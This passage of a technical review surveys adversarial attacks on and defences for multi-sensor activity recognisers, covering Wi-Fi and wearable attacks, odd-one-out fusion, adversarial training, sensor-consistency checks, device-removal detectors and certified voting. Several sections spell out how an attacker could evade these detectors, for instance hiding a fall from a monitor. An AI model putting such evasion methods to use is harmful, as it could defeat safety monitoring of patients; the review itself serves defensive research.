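where c is the speed of light. A relay that forwards the Wi-Fi signal while turning its phase at this rate creates a reflection from a hand that isn't there. At 2.4 GHz, a path that changes by one metre a second shifts the frequency by 8 Hz.

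In live tests with 15 volunteers and 5,382 gestures, two versions of the attack produced the chosen label 73.6% and 70.4% of the time. These rates count only the pairs of true and false gestures for which the method found a strategy. The first version found one for 63.3% of the 30 pairs and the second for 93.3%. If all pairs are weighted equally and those without a strategy count as failures, the overall rates are about 47% and 66%. Even so, this is strong evidence that a live attacker without access to the model can make a Wi-Fi recogniser output a chosen label.

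A third method changes the known part of the packets at the sender. If the sender transmits x′ but the receiver still uses x in its calculation, the result is Hx′/x instead of H. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing* reports a success rate of 90.47% for activity recognition, in live tests with 35 participants over three months. The rate is higher than in *WiAdv*, but the attacker must control the sender, which is closer to hacking a device than to attacking from outside the room.

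### Has anyone physically attacked two fused streams at once?

No one appears to have published an experiment that physically disturbed two kinds of sensor in a fused activity recogniser at the same time. The joint attacks described earlier all changed numbers in recorded data.

*WiAdv*, which targets Widar3.0, comes closest to a physical attack on fused sensors. Widar3.0 typically combines six Wi-Fi receivers, each of which counts as a separate stream under the definition used here. One transmission can reach all six because they receive signals through the same air. But receivers of the same kind that share a medium resemble streams computed from one camera, and they offer little of the protection that fusion is supposed to provide. To fool a system that combines a wrist accelerometer with a Wi-Fi receiver, an attacker would have to manipulate two unrelated physical channels and make the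 results agree.

Sound might interfere with both the accelerometer and the gyroscope in a wearable device. Trippel and colleagues note that earlier attacks used resonant sound to disable gyroscopes. But the two sensors may resonate at different frequencies, and disabling a gyroscope is much easier than making its output match a false accelerometer signal.

The closest physical evidence comes from autonomous driving. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) optimised the shape of a roadside object so that a fused perception system would fail to detect it. The shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several objects and fusion methods. The researchers also printed an object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR, but the attack caused collisions only in a simulator.

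That study shows that an attacker can physically deceive two different sensors at once. The result transfers poorly to wearables, because both driving sensors measure the same object, which the attacker can take time to shape, whereas accelerometers on the wrist and ankle have only the wearer in common.

### Acting before the window is complete

An attacker who controls the link can hold back a whole window of readings and see all of it before altering any. Sound and radio waves act immediately, so an attacker who uses them must disturb the first reading before knowing the rest. That attacker must either predict the later readings, as Kurniawan and colleagues' generator in effect does, or prepare a pattern that works whatever those readings are.

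Overlapping windows add a constraint. Since each MHealth reading belongs to ten windows, a universal perturbation of ten seconds would line up properly with only one of them. The attacker can avoid this by repeating a one-second pattern of 50 readings:

δ(t + 50) = δ(t)

Every window then contains the same perturbation, but the attacker can choose only 50 values per channel instead of 500. If the attacker doesn't know when the windows start, the pattern also has to work from any of 50 starting points.

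Timing is even less certain when the attack is delivered physically. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) describes a universal Wi-Fi attack whose optimisation allows for imperfect synchronisation between devices and for distortion in the air. It was tested on user authentication and breathing monitoring, not activity recognition. Zhou and colleagues prepare the attack beforehand and use motion detection to find the start of a gesture. This method suits a short gesture with a clear beginning better than a fall, which is partly over by the time it can be detected.

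Because the windows overlap, a one-second fall appears in about ten of them. If one correct label is enough to raise the alarm, an attacker hiding the fall has to change all ten. At the December 2025 preprint's success rate of 96.46% per window, the attack would hide the fall about 70% of the time if the windows were independent. At a rate of 70% per window, it would work less than 3% of the time. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the real chances are probably better. Causing a false alarm is much easier, because the attacker needs to succeed in only one of ten windows.

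## Can fusion be trained to ignore a corrupted stream?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a fused model to ignore a corrupted stream, because every stream in the training data is accurate. Defenders can teach it to do so by attacking it during training. On kitchen videos, this preserves most of the model's accuracy when one stream is corrupted, provided the model also learns which stream to leave out. Protection against several corrupted streams is much less certain.

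### How the odd-one-out defence works

Yang, Lin and colleagues designed a defence for middle and late fusion that relies on disagreement between streams. If the frames and the sound both suggest washing a pan while the optical flow suggests opening a drawer, the flow is probably the corrupted stream. They start from a model trained on clean data, keep its feature extractors fixed and replace the fusion step. With k streams, the new step works as follows:

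1. An odd-one-out network o reads the features z₁ to zₖ and returns k + 1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that each stream is corrupted, and the last is the probability that all of them are clean.
2. A set of k + 1 small fusion networks, or branches, reads the same features. Branch eᵢ leaves out stream i, and the last branch uses every stream.
3. The model adds up the branches, each weighted by the matching probability: Σᵢ o(z)ᵢ · eᵢ(z).
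4. The remaining layers turn this sum into a label.

For each training clip, the researchers compute k perturbations, one per stream, against the defended model in its current state. They then adjust the odd-one-out network and the branches together to lower two losses. One is the usual recognition loss, on the clean clip and on each attacked version. The other teaches the network to name the corrupted stream:

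−log o(z)ₖ₊₁ − Σᵢ log o(z₁, …, zᵢ*, …, zₖ)ᵢ

Here zᵢ* denotes the features of stream i after the attack. The first term is small when the network recognises clean input as clean, and each of the other terms is small when the network correctly identifies the attacked stream.

The weighting is gradual, so a corrupted stream still has some influence unless the network is certain. Take the earlier example with contributions of 4, 3 and 2 to the margin, and suppose that the branches simply add the contributions they receive. If the network gives a weight w to the branch without stream 1 and the rest to the full branch, and the attacker pushes the first contribution to c, the fused margin is

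5w + (1 − w)(5 + c) = 5 + (1 − w)c

Without the defence, w is 0 and the label flips once c falls below −5. With w = 0.9, c has to fall below −50. The attacker has to shift c by 54 instead of 9, which is six times as far but not impossible. He can also try to lower w.

### Results on kitchen videos

Yang, Lin and colleagues compared their defence with two older ones, gating and latent ensembling, which they retrained on attacked clips. Latent ensembling joins the features and passes them through a linear network. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker had full knowledge of each defended model. The table gives verb accuracy in percent on EPIC-Kitchens. Undefended models were right less than 1% of the time under the same attacks.

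| Stream attacked | Latent ensembling | Gating | Odd-one-out | Two clean streams only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 60.9 | 61.5 | – |
| Video frames | 22.3 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| Optical flow | 25.4 | 35.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Audio | 20.4 | 21.3 | 46.5 | 53.9 |

The odd-one-out model comes within 2 to 8 points of a model that never receives the corrupted stream. It does less well at naming the whole action, which requires both the right verb and the right noun. Its accuracy on this task falls from 31.4% on clean clips to 16.8% when the attacker changes the frames, partly because the frames contain much of the information about objects.

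The odd-one-out network identifies the corrupted stream in 73.4% of cases for the frames, 84.7% for the sound and 88.6% for the flow, compared with 25% for guessing. It recognises clean input in only 66.8% of cases, so it wrongly flags a stream in about a third of clean clips. This may be because the loss counts each clip once as clean and three times as attacked, whereas nearly all input in daily use is clean. These mistakes reduce accuracy only slightly, because two streams are usually enough to identify the verb, but they would make the network a poor detector of attacks.

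Identifying the corrupted stream is essential on this dataset. When the researchers replaced the odd-one-out network with one that guesses at random, verb accuracy under attack fell to 0.0% for every stream. Identification matters less on CMU-MOSI, a collection of filmed opinions that the model classifies as positive or negative. When the sound was attacked, accuracy was 74.5% with the random network and 73.2% with the trained one. The trained network improved accuracy by 8 points when the video was attacked and by 3 points when the text was attacked.

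The network also works better when the streams share more information. On KITTI, where any one of the three inputs is nearly enough to detect cars, it identified the corrupted input in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases and recognised clean input in 96.2%. Average precision for cars stayed between 85.1% and 89.8% under attack, compared with 90.6% on clean data.

### How demanding were the attacks?

Yang, Lin and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the defences when they used a weaker attack, computing the perturbations on a single-stream model and transferring them to the defended ones. Gating kept 52.0% to 56.9% verb accuracy and the odd-one-out model 53.2% to 58.0%, a gap of little more than one point, compared with 13 to 25 points under adaptive attack.

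The odd-one-out model also resisted direct changes to the features, getting 48.7% to 53.6% of verbs right, and targeted attacks, getting 45.1% to 56.6% right. However, its accuracy on clean clips was 60.2% and 60.8% in these tests and 61.5% in the main test, so the researchers apparently trained a separate model against each kind of attack. If so, the results don't show that one model can resist all of them.

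Even the adaptive attacks leave a gap. They ran for ten steps and tried only to raise the recognition loss. Once the odd-one-out network is nearly certain, small changes to the corrupted stream hardly affect that loss, so the gradient gives the attacker little to follow. He could instead

maximise L + λ(sₖ₊₁ − sᵢ)

where sₖ₊₁ and sᵢ are the network's logits for "all clean" and "stream i is corrupted", and λ sets the importance of deceiving it. Logits don't flatten out as probabilities do. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient may have been enough, but Yang, Lin and colleagues didn't try an attack aimed at the odd-one-out network.

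The defence also limits training to a small share of the parameters in only some models. On KITTI, the researchers trained 6.8 million parameters and left 201.1 million fixed. On EPIC-Kitchens, the new fusion step had 57.9 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the fixed extractors.

### Several corrupted streams

The defence assumes at least three streams, of which at most one is corrupted. With two streams, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Covering up to t corrupted streams out of k takes one branch for every set of streams the model might have to leave out:

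1 + C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) + … + C(k, t)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j streams from k. The eight MHealth sensor groups need 9 branches to cover one corrupted group, 37 (1 + 8 + 28) to cover two, and 93 to cover three. Training gets more expensive too. To cover two groups, the developer would have to compute 36 attacks for each training window, or 360 gradients if each attack takes ten steps.

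Treating each device as one stream would require far fewer branches. An attacker who takes over the ankle device controls three sensor groups at once, and defending against that would take 93 branches if every group were a separate stream. With the chest, wrist and ankle devices as the three streams, four branches are enough. However, the model would then discard a whole device even when only one of its sensors is corrupted.

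That loss may be small on some systems. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) describes a wearable recogniser that combines the devices' class probabilities. Losing any one device lowered its macro F1 by less than 0.9 points. The test simulated failures such as an empty battery, not an attack, so it measures only the performance lost by leaving out a device already identified as the one to ignore. The MHealth network would need rebuilding before it could use the odd-one-out defence, because it mixes its channels in the first layer and has no separate features to compare.

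Adding more branches doesn't solve the problem of corrupted streams that agree with each other. Suppose an attacker changes two of three streams so that both weakly indicate sitting, while the clean one indicates walking. If the streams contribute −0.5, −0.5 and 2 to the margin for walking, their sum is 1 and the label is right. But an odd-one-out network may identify the clean stream as the exception and leave it out. The margin is then −1, so the defence causes an error that simple addition would have avoided.

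Hacking only the camera could corrupt two of the EPIC-Kitchens recogniser's streams, because the frames and the optical flow both come from it. The uncorrupted sound could then be the odd one out. Yang, Lin and colleagues leave attacks on several streams to future work.

### Adversarial training on one sensor or both

Instead of learning which stream to leave out, a model can learn to be less sensitive to attacks in general. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that

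minimise the average over x of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with δ inside the budget

Training first finds a damaging perturbation for each example and then adjusts the whole network to classify the perturbed example correctly. In a fused model, the developer has to decide which streams to attack during training.

Wang and colleagues tested this choice on the camera and LiDAR detectors described earlier. Training against attacks on the whole camera image helped the detector that joins features, but it made the early-fusion detector less robust to those same attacks, except at strengths that defeated every model. Training against LiDAR attacks made early fusion more robust to attacks on the whole scene, but the original detector withstood attacks confined to the cars better than any of the retrained ones.

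Training against attacks on one sensor also tended to make detectors more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Camera training greatly reduced robustness to LiDAR attacks, while LiDAR training caused a smaller loss of robustness to camera attacks. The exception was the version that joins features, which lost no robustness to camera attacks after training on LiDAR attacks confined to cars.

Some of the lost robustness is lost accuracy on clean data. Camera training cut the early-fusion detector's score on clean Waymo frames from 0.361 to 0.200, and a detector is unlikely to score higher under attack than on clean frames. The drop on KITTI was smaller, from 0.478 to 0.411.

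The linear example from Kim and Ghosh, in which a model splits its weight on one quantity between two sensors, may explain the rest. Training only against attacks on the first sensor encourages the model to shift weight to the second. This makes it more robust to attacks on the first sensor but more vulnerable to attacks on the second. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether their detectors shifted weight this way.

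Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, attacking both sensors during training, and concluded that it "does not significantly boost adversarial robustness". The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) nevertheless presents this joint training as the countermeasure they propose. Early fusion became somewhat more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole LiDAR scene. The detector that joins features remained worse than its original version under camera attacks, and every jointly trained detector was worse than the original when LiDAR attacks were confined to cars.

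This result may not generalise. On AVOD, the detector that takes LiDAR input as a view from above, joint training made the camera channel much more robust than LiDAR training alone did. The choice of training attack also mattered, since joint training on attacks confined to cars nearly always beat joint training on full-scene attacks, even when the test used full-scene attacks. Wang and colleagues also trained with a one-step attack to save time. Models trained that way sometimes learn to resist only the one-step attack, so a slower method might have given joint training a better result.

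Yang, Lin and colleagues compared their odd-one-out model with adversarial training of a whole network on CMU-MOSI. Under attack, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate, at 69.9% to 74.4% compared with 66.1% to 73.2%. On clean data, its accuracy was only 61.2%, compared with 82.0% for the odd-one-out model. Networks usually do better on clean data than under attack, so this one may have seen too few clean examples in training. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data.

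### SecureSense

The best-known defence built specifically for activity recognition uses only one kind of sensor. Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *SecureSense*, trained a network to recognise six activities, including falls, from the strength of Wi-Fi signals between two routers with three pairs of antennas. For each training sample, they make one copy with a one-step gradient attack and another with random noise. The network then learns to give all three versions similar probabilities. If p, p′ and p″ are those probabilities and p̄ is their average, the training loss is the usual recognition loss on the clean sample plus

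(D(p‖p̄) + D(p′‖p̄) + D(p″‖p̄)) / 3

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Training takes about three times as long as usual, and the defence adds no work afterwards.

Under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 4.5%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The defended network's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 80.3%. Defense-GAN, an older method that uses a generative network to remove perturbations, reached 81.1% at that budget but did worse than the defended network on average over all the budgets.

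The paper also reports a "bimodal attack" which, despite its name, applies both a one-step gradient attack and random noise to the same Wi-Fi signal. Yang, Zou and Xie call it harder to defend against, but the noise seems to weaken the attack. At the highest level, the undefended network was right 15.9% of the time, more often than under the gradient attack alone. The defended network was right 84.5% of the time.

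These accuracies probably overstate the protection. All the gradient attacks took a single step, and Yang, Zou and Xie don't say whether they computed the test attacks on the defended network or the original one. If they used the original, the results measure only resistance to transferred perturbations, and gating looked nearly as good as the odd-one-out defence in that kind of test.

The defended network's accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.9% as the perturbation budget increased from 0 to 0.05, which adds to the doubt. An attack that follows the defended network's own gradient should rarely improve its accuracy. Either the perturbations came from another model, or the network had learned to recognise traces of the one-step method. A many-step attack computed on the defended network would settle the question.

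*SecureSense* comes closest to testing fusion in an experiment where the attacker changes the signal at only one of three antennas. The experiment used the paper's second task, identifying 12 people by their walk. At an attack budget of 0.3, the undefended network's accuracy was 49.5% with one antenna under attack and 4.6% with all three. The defence raised these figures to 82.4% and 62.6%, respectively. The clean antennas helped, but the experiment used a one-step attack, which is weak. All three antennas also belong to the same receiver, so someone who breaks into it can alter all their signals.

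### Training against joint attacks

When the attacker can change every stream, a defence has to make the model less sensitive to all of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues try to do this with VARMAT, which adds a penalty to adversarial training:

L(f(x + δ), y) + β · Σₘ ‖∇L with respect to xₘ‖

Here xₘ stands for the features of stream m, and β sets the penalty's strength. The gradient's size measures how quickly a change in that stream raises the loss, so the most vulnerable streams contribute most to the penalty.

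They tested the defence by changing the features of all the streams together. One of their attacks also shifts the budget towards the most vulnerable streams. It estimates each stream's share of the total vulnerability, divides the shares by 0.5, and applies softmax. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become budgets of 52%, 29% and 19%. The shift is mild, and with three streams the formula can never give one stream more than 79% of the budget.

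The table shows accuracy in percent under this attack at its highest strength, counting only examples that the model also classifies correctly without an attack. The ranges cover four methods of fast adversarial training.

| Dataset | Undefended | Adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI (opinions) | 0.0 | 53.6–58.9 | 58.2–65.0 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 3.8 | 35.8–47.7 | 52.4–58.0 |
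| AVMNIST (digits) | 0.0 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.8–8.5 |

The penalty helped in every case, but the last two rows are less impressive than they look. The UR-FUNNY task is to decide whether a passage is humorous, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. On AVMNIST, which has ten digits, such a model would score about 10%, more than any of the defended models. Plain adversarial training may also have been a weak baseline, because it used perturbations of 1% of the features' size while the test used 50%.

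An experiment by the same researchers shows that testing attacks only on features can be misleading. A variant that penalised the size of the features as well as the gradient kept 72.8% to 75.8% accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under the strongest ordinary attack on the features, better than VARMAT itself. When the researchers attacked the inputs instead, the variant's accuracy fell to between 2.8% and 29.5%. VARMAT did better, but its accuracy ranged from 9.6% to 53.7%, depending on the training method. The researchers acknowledge that some of these input changes may have exceeded what real data could contain. Even so, someone attacking a wearable would change its sensor readings rather than the features, and one version of VARMAT offered almost no protection against input changes.

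Two defences come closer to activity recognition. Zhang, Liang and colleagues train on joint attacks against sound and picture, including their own attack that drives the two streams apart. To save time, they compute a perturbation on a few sampled frames and copy it across the surrounding segment of the clip. They report a large gain in robustness on Kinetics-Sounds. The other defence is the reweighter described earlier, which Liu and colleagues combined with adversarial training. Its gain against joint attacks on NTU was far larger than any that Wang and colleagues found for their driving detectors, so training can help against joint attacks. The reweighter did much less well on iMiGUE, however.

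## Can tampering be detected, or robustness proved?

Besides training a recogniser to resist corrupted streams, an operator can check for tampering or use a design that provably withstands certain attacks. Detection works best against an attacker who controls one sensor and isn't trying to evade the detector. Proofs hold even against an attacker who knows everything about the system, but each covers only certain kinds of change, and existing proofs don't cover the changes a hacked wearable can make well.

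### Checking the sensors against physics

Suppose the gyroscope in an ankle device reports a turn of 30 degrees a second about a horizontal axis for two seconds. The device should then have turned by 60 degrees. The accelerometer beside it measures gravity as well as movement, so the direction of gravity in its readings should also have turned by about 60 degrees. If that direction hasn't changed, at least one of the two sensors is probably wrong. The general rule is

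dg/dt = −ω × g

where g is gravity as seen from the device, ω is the rate of turn, and × is the vector product. The rule says nothing about turns around a vertical axis, which leave the direction of gravity unchanged. An attacker can therefore invent such turns without failing the test.

Gyroscope error limits how long the test can run. A constant error of 1 degree a second adds 2 degrees over two seconds, but 60 degrees over a minute. Fast movement causes larger errors, because the accelerometer can't separate gravity from the acceleration of the leg. A sideways acceleration of half a g tilts the apparent direction of gravity by 27 degrees. A loose strap adds to this error by letting the device bounce. The test therefore has to allow larger disagreements during running than during sitting, so an attacker can hide larger changes while the wearer is running.

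Sensors on different limbs constrain each other much less than an accelerometer and gyroscope that share one device's rigid case. The wrist and ankle have several joints between them, so someone can walk with a hand in a pocket or wave while standing still. A swinging leg makes some wrist movements more likely but doesn't rule out the others. A check between limbs therefore has to learn what is typical, as the odd-one-out network does, and it will sometimes flag people who move unusually.

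*Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2019) describes a physical test of this kind, built for four smartphones and a small sensor board. It compares the rotation measured by the gyroscope with the change in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field measured by the magnetometer. The two should agree as the device turns. Of the two sensors, sound can disturb only the gyroscope and a magnetic coil only the magnetometer, so an attacker with just one of these tools makes the measurements disagree. The test has at least twice as much measurement noise as a test on one sensor.

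Their other detector looks for anomalies in a single sensor. It can catch crude interference, but not an attacker who replays a genuine earlier recording. Comparing two sensors can catch a replay, provided the attacker doesn't control every sensor. The comparison is therefore suitable against sound or magnets from outside the device, but not against an attacker who has hacked the device's software and can change all its readings.

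Tharayil and colleagues also cite a news report about students in China who had to log 10,000 steps a day and used devices that generated 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour on their phones. If such a device swings the phone, its sensors give consistent readings because the phone really is moving. A consistency test can show that the readings fit some movement, but not that a person made it.

Researchers still recommend consistency checks between sensors more often than they test those checks against determined attackers. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured five fusion designs under eleven kinds of perturbation and concluded that fusion doesn't inherently make a system robust. It proposes monitoring consistency between sensors in future designs.

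### What an attacker gives up to stay consistent

An attacker who controls both the accelerometer and the gyroscope can include the test in his objective:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + λ · Σ ‖dg/dt + ω × g‖²

The first term pushes the recogniser towards the target label t. The second adds up the contradictions between the altered readings over the window, weighted by λ. The MHealth attacks described earlier have no such term, so they don't show how well an attack would work with one.

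Checking the accelerometer against the gyroscope still leaves an attacker some freedom. Together the sensors return six numbers at each moment, and a rigid object can also move in six ways, along three directions and around three axes. Some movement would therefore explain any pair of readings, and the test can only reject movements that a person couldn't make. If the gyroscope reports a turn of 60 degrees while the accelerometer shows no change, the device would have to be accelerating at 1 g to explain the difference. After one second it would be moving at almost 10 metres a second, far too fast for someone sitting in a chair, but after a tenth of a second it would be moving at only 1 metre a second, which is normal for a foot. So the attacker has to avoid long contradictions between the sensors but can still add short jolts.

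Adding a magnetometer makes the test stricter. It brings the number of readings from six to nine but adds no degrees of freedom to the motion, so in a steady magnetic field the attacker can choose only about six of the nine freely. If the changes that best fool the recogniser are spread evenly over the nine readings, the perturbation's norm must be about √(9/6) ≈ 1.22 times as large to have the same effect. This increase is modest, and the estimate leaves out iron furniture and wiring, which distort the field indoors and force the defender to tolerate more disagreement between sensors.

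An attacker who controls only the accelerometer is much more constrained, because the altered readings have to match those of an accurate gyroscope. The test needs both sensors, so it would not protect the accelerometer in the MHealth chest device, which has no gyroscope.

### Finding the compromised device

Another kind of check compares the recogniser's outputs instead of the sensor readings. Kurniawan, Ohsita and two co-authors developed one in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, the 2023 preprint that described attacks on MHealth through the ankle, wrist and chest sensors. The figures below come from the preprint; a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Results in Engineering* in December 2024.

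If an attack works only because of the ankle readings, removing them should make the wrong label disappear. An ordinary network can't cope with missing inputs, so the researchers trained what they call a feature-removable model. It sets the excluded channels to zero and scales up the rest, by 23/14 if the nine ankle channels are missing. During training, they excluded channels at random and penalised the model 20 times as heavily for missing the true activity as for naming a false one. When the remaining sensors can't distinguish two activities, the model learns to give both a high score. The detector then works as follows:

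1. It runs the model on all the channels and notes every activity that scores above a threshold α.
2. It removes one device at a time and runs the model again.
3. If the score of a noted activity changes by more than a second threshold, β, it marks the removed device as suspicious.

Suppose an attacked window scores 0.9 for jumping. Removing the ankle sensor's data lowers the score to 0.1, while removing the wrist sensor's data lowers it only to 0.85. With the threshold β set to 0.1, the detector flags the ankle sensor but not the wrist sensor.

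The researchers tested the detector on the attacks described earlier, each from a single device, and counted only those that had succeeded. With suitable thresholds, the detector missed fewer than 3% of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6% of clean windows.

A false-alarm rate of 6% is high for daily use. If an attacker alters one window in 1,000, the detector finds about 97 of the 100 altered windows in every 100,000. It also raises almost 6,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but neighbouring windows overlap and tend to produce the same mistake.

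The detector also has to identify which device was compromised. The preprint reports an average recall of 0.92, meaning that the detector marked 92% of the compromised sensors, and a precision of 0.72, meaning that 28% of the sensors it marked had not been compromised. The average recall is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, in which recall is 1.00 for all but eight combinations of device, true activity and target, and at least 0.79 for those eight. A simple average would be above 0.99.

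The low precision may come from the two routes to a wrong label described earlier. If the altered ankle readings outweigh the others, only removing the ankle device undoes the attack. If they turn accurate wrist readings into evidence for the wrong label, removing the wrist device also undoes it, so the detector marks both. Precision was lowest, at 0.21, for an ankle attack that made climbing stairs look like walking.

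Once the operator knows which device to distrust, the same model can continue without it. Average precision stays at 0.97 or above and recall at 0.99, but results are worse for some activities. Without the ankle device, precision for climbing stairs falls to 0.71, so many windows labelled as stairs show something else. High recall is also easier to achieve here because the model can name several activities at once. A monitor that has to choose one would make more mistakes.

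### Did the attacker know about the detector?

The attacker knew the model but didn't try to evade the check. The researchers trained the attack generator directly against the feature-removable model, but only to produce the target label when all devices were present. They didn't train it to keep the results similar when a device was missing.

The preprint argues that every successful attack leaves this trace, because by definition it changes the result when the attacked sensor is included. This is a better argument than exists for most detectors. The preprint cites work by Carlini showing that attackers could evade every detection method examined. But the argument assumes that the other devices contradict the false label, and the procedure leaves attackers several ways to avoid detection.

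An attacker can choose a label that the other devices can't rule out. The model already gives that label a high score without the compromised device, so the scores with and without it hardly differ. The preprint acknowledges this weakness, citing a wrist attack that turns standing into sitting, where recall was 0.79. More sensors would help if they can distinguish the two activities.

The attacker can also hide an activity without inventing another. The detector examines only activities that score above α, so if the attacker pushes the score for a fall below that threshold and raises no other score above it, the detector has nothing to compare and flags no device. The operator can close this gap by treating a window without a label as a warning. The detector can also miss a false label if α is 0.7, one of the settings in the experiments. The recogniser accepts any label that scores above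 0.6, so it would accept a false label that scores 0.65, which the detector would ignore.

An attacker who controls two devices could train each to produce the false label on its own, so removing either one would change little. Removing devices in pairs might expose this, but with only three devices, that would leave one device for checking the other two.

### Surviving faults is different from surviving attacks

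Some recognisers already cope with bad data. *Centaur* (Xaviar, Yang and Ardakanian, 2024) repairs the readings before classifying them. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to restore damaged windows of sensor data. A second network then uses attention to combine the sensor channels and recognises the activity.

The damage in training is random and consists of noise with standard deviation σ, gaps of random length, or both. On OPPORTUNITY, a dataset with many worn sensors, noise of σ = 0.1 cut accuracy from 89.2% to 67.9%, and the repair raised it to 88.1%. On PAMAP2, which has sensors at the wrist, chest and ankle, a version trained with σ = 0.1 stayed above 99% accuracy at that noise level. When the noise doubled, its accuracy fell to 69.5%, while that of two rival models fell to about 25%. Results for a new user would probably be worse,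 because Xaviar and colleagues split the windows at random between training and testing on PAMAP2 and several other datasets, including MHealth, so the same people could appear in both.

*Centaur* is designed to handle sensor faults and isn't presented as a defence against attackers. The linear model from the start of the report shows the difference. If n weights have the same size w, random noise of size σ in each reading typically moves the score by σ · w · √n, because most of the noise cancels. An attacker who changes every reading by σ can move the score by σ · w · n, which is √n times as far. *Centaur*'s MHealth windows have 40 time steps and 23 channels, so n is 920 and √n is about 30. In this rough model, a classifier that withstands random noise of 0.1 has only been shown to withstand chosen changes of about 0.003.

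The repair step might remove some attacks, but an attacker who knows the system can calculate the gradient through both networks and look for changes that survive the repair. *Centaur* could be more useful after another check has identified a bad stretch of data, say from the ankle sensor. The operator can then delete that stretch and let the autoencoder fill the gap. However, the autoencoder learned to fill short gaps, and a hacked device might be unusable for hours.

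### A guarantee from a vote

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular decision. The simplest kind comes from voting. Suppose each of the eight MHealth sensor groups has its own classifier, and for some window seven vote for walking and one for sitting. An attacker who corrupts two groups can at worst move two votes from walking to sitting, which leaves 5 to 3. With three groups, he can force a 4 to 4 tie, and the result may reverse. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the decision is safe against r corrupted groups whenever

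a − b > 2r

The proof holds even if the attacker knows every parameter and replaces the readings with any values. It requires each classifier to receive only its own group's data, but does not rely on perturbations transferring poorly between sensors.

As with the odd-one-out defence, each device should count as one voter, because hacking the ankle device alone corrupts three groups, which is enough to produce the tie. With three devices, corrupting any one of them cannot change the result of a unanimous vote, but a 2 to 1 vote has no such guarantee.

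The vote is guaranteed to give the correct label only when all three single-device networks are right, so the least accurate network limits how many windows the guarantee can cover. The networks that Kurniawan and colleagues trained on single devices had an average recall of 84% for the chest, 92% for the wrist and 97% for the ankle. Counting all activities equally, the guarantee could therefore cover at most 84% of windows, and might cover as few as 73%. Their fused network was right 99% of the time, but without any guarantee.

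### MMCert

Other certificates are based on a majority vote among the model's predictions for many random versions of the same input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add random noise to the input and prove that the majority label can't change under perturbations up to a certain total size. In *MMCert* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues extend this idea to models with several input streams by deleting data instead of adding noise. They call it the first certified defence for such models.

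MMCert keeps k₁ randomly chosen elements of one stream and k₂ of another, and discards the rest. An element could be a video frame, a pixel or a single audio sample. The system classifies 100 of these reduced inputs and returns the most common label. If the attacker has changed r₁ of the n₁ elements in one stream and r₂ of the n₂ in the other, a reduced input contains none of his changes with probability

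q = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] · [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)]

Here C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Apart from a tiny rounding correction, the label is safe if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

where p_A is a lower limit on the winner's share of all possible votes and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The rule has the same form as the one for sensor groups, because the attacker can reverse at most the share of votes that his changes reach.

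The main test used RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors speak with one of seven emotions. MMCert kept 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio samples in each clip. With eight changed elements in each stream, q is 0.61, so the winning label has to lead by 78 percentage points. MMCert could still guarantee the correct label for more than 40% of the test clips, while an older method that treats both streams as one long list could not do so for any.

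With ten changed elements in each stream, MMCert's certified accuracy was zero because 100 samples were too few for any model to pass. The required lead is then 93 points, but even a unanimous vote of 100 samples proves only that p_A is at least 0.915 at the experiments' confidence level. A unanimous vote of 1,000 samples would be enough, but with 12 changed elements the required lead exceeds 100 points, so more samples no longer help.

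Each prediction takes 100 runs of the model and uses less than 5% of the video frames and about 1% of the sound. Ordinary networks do badly on so little data, so Wang, Fu and colleagues retrained theirs on similarly reduced inputs. This must lower accuracy somewhat on clean clips, but they compared MMCert only with the older certified method, not with an ordinary fused model, so the size of the loss is unknown.

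The larger problem for wearables is that the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes a few elements, though each can change by any amount. Eight audio samples last less than half a millisecond, while most of the attacks in this report change nearly every reading in at least one stream. If an attacker rewrites a whole stream, q is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. MMCert could suit brief interference with a sensor, but it doesn't cover a hacked device. Treating whole devices as the elements would cover that case, and with one device in each reduced input, the method becomes the simple vote described above.

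### Has anyone certified an activity recogniser?

The MMCert paper tests its method only on RAVDESS and KITTI Road, where the task is to find the road in camera and depth images. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists Kinetics-400, a collection of human-action videos, among the datasets, which gives the impression that MMCert has been tested on activity recognition.

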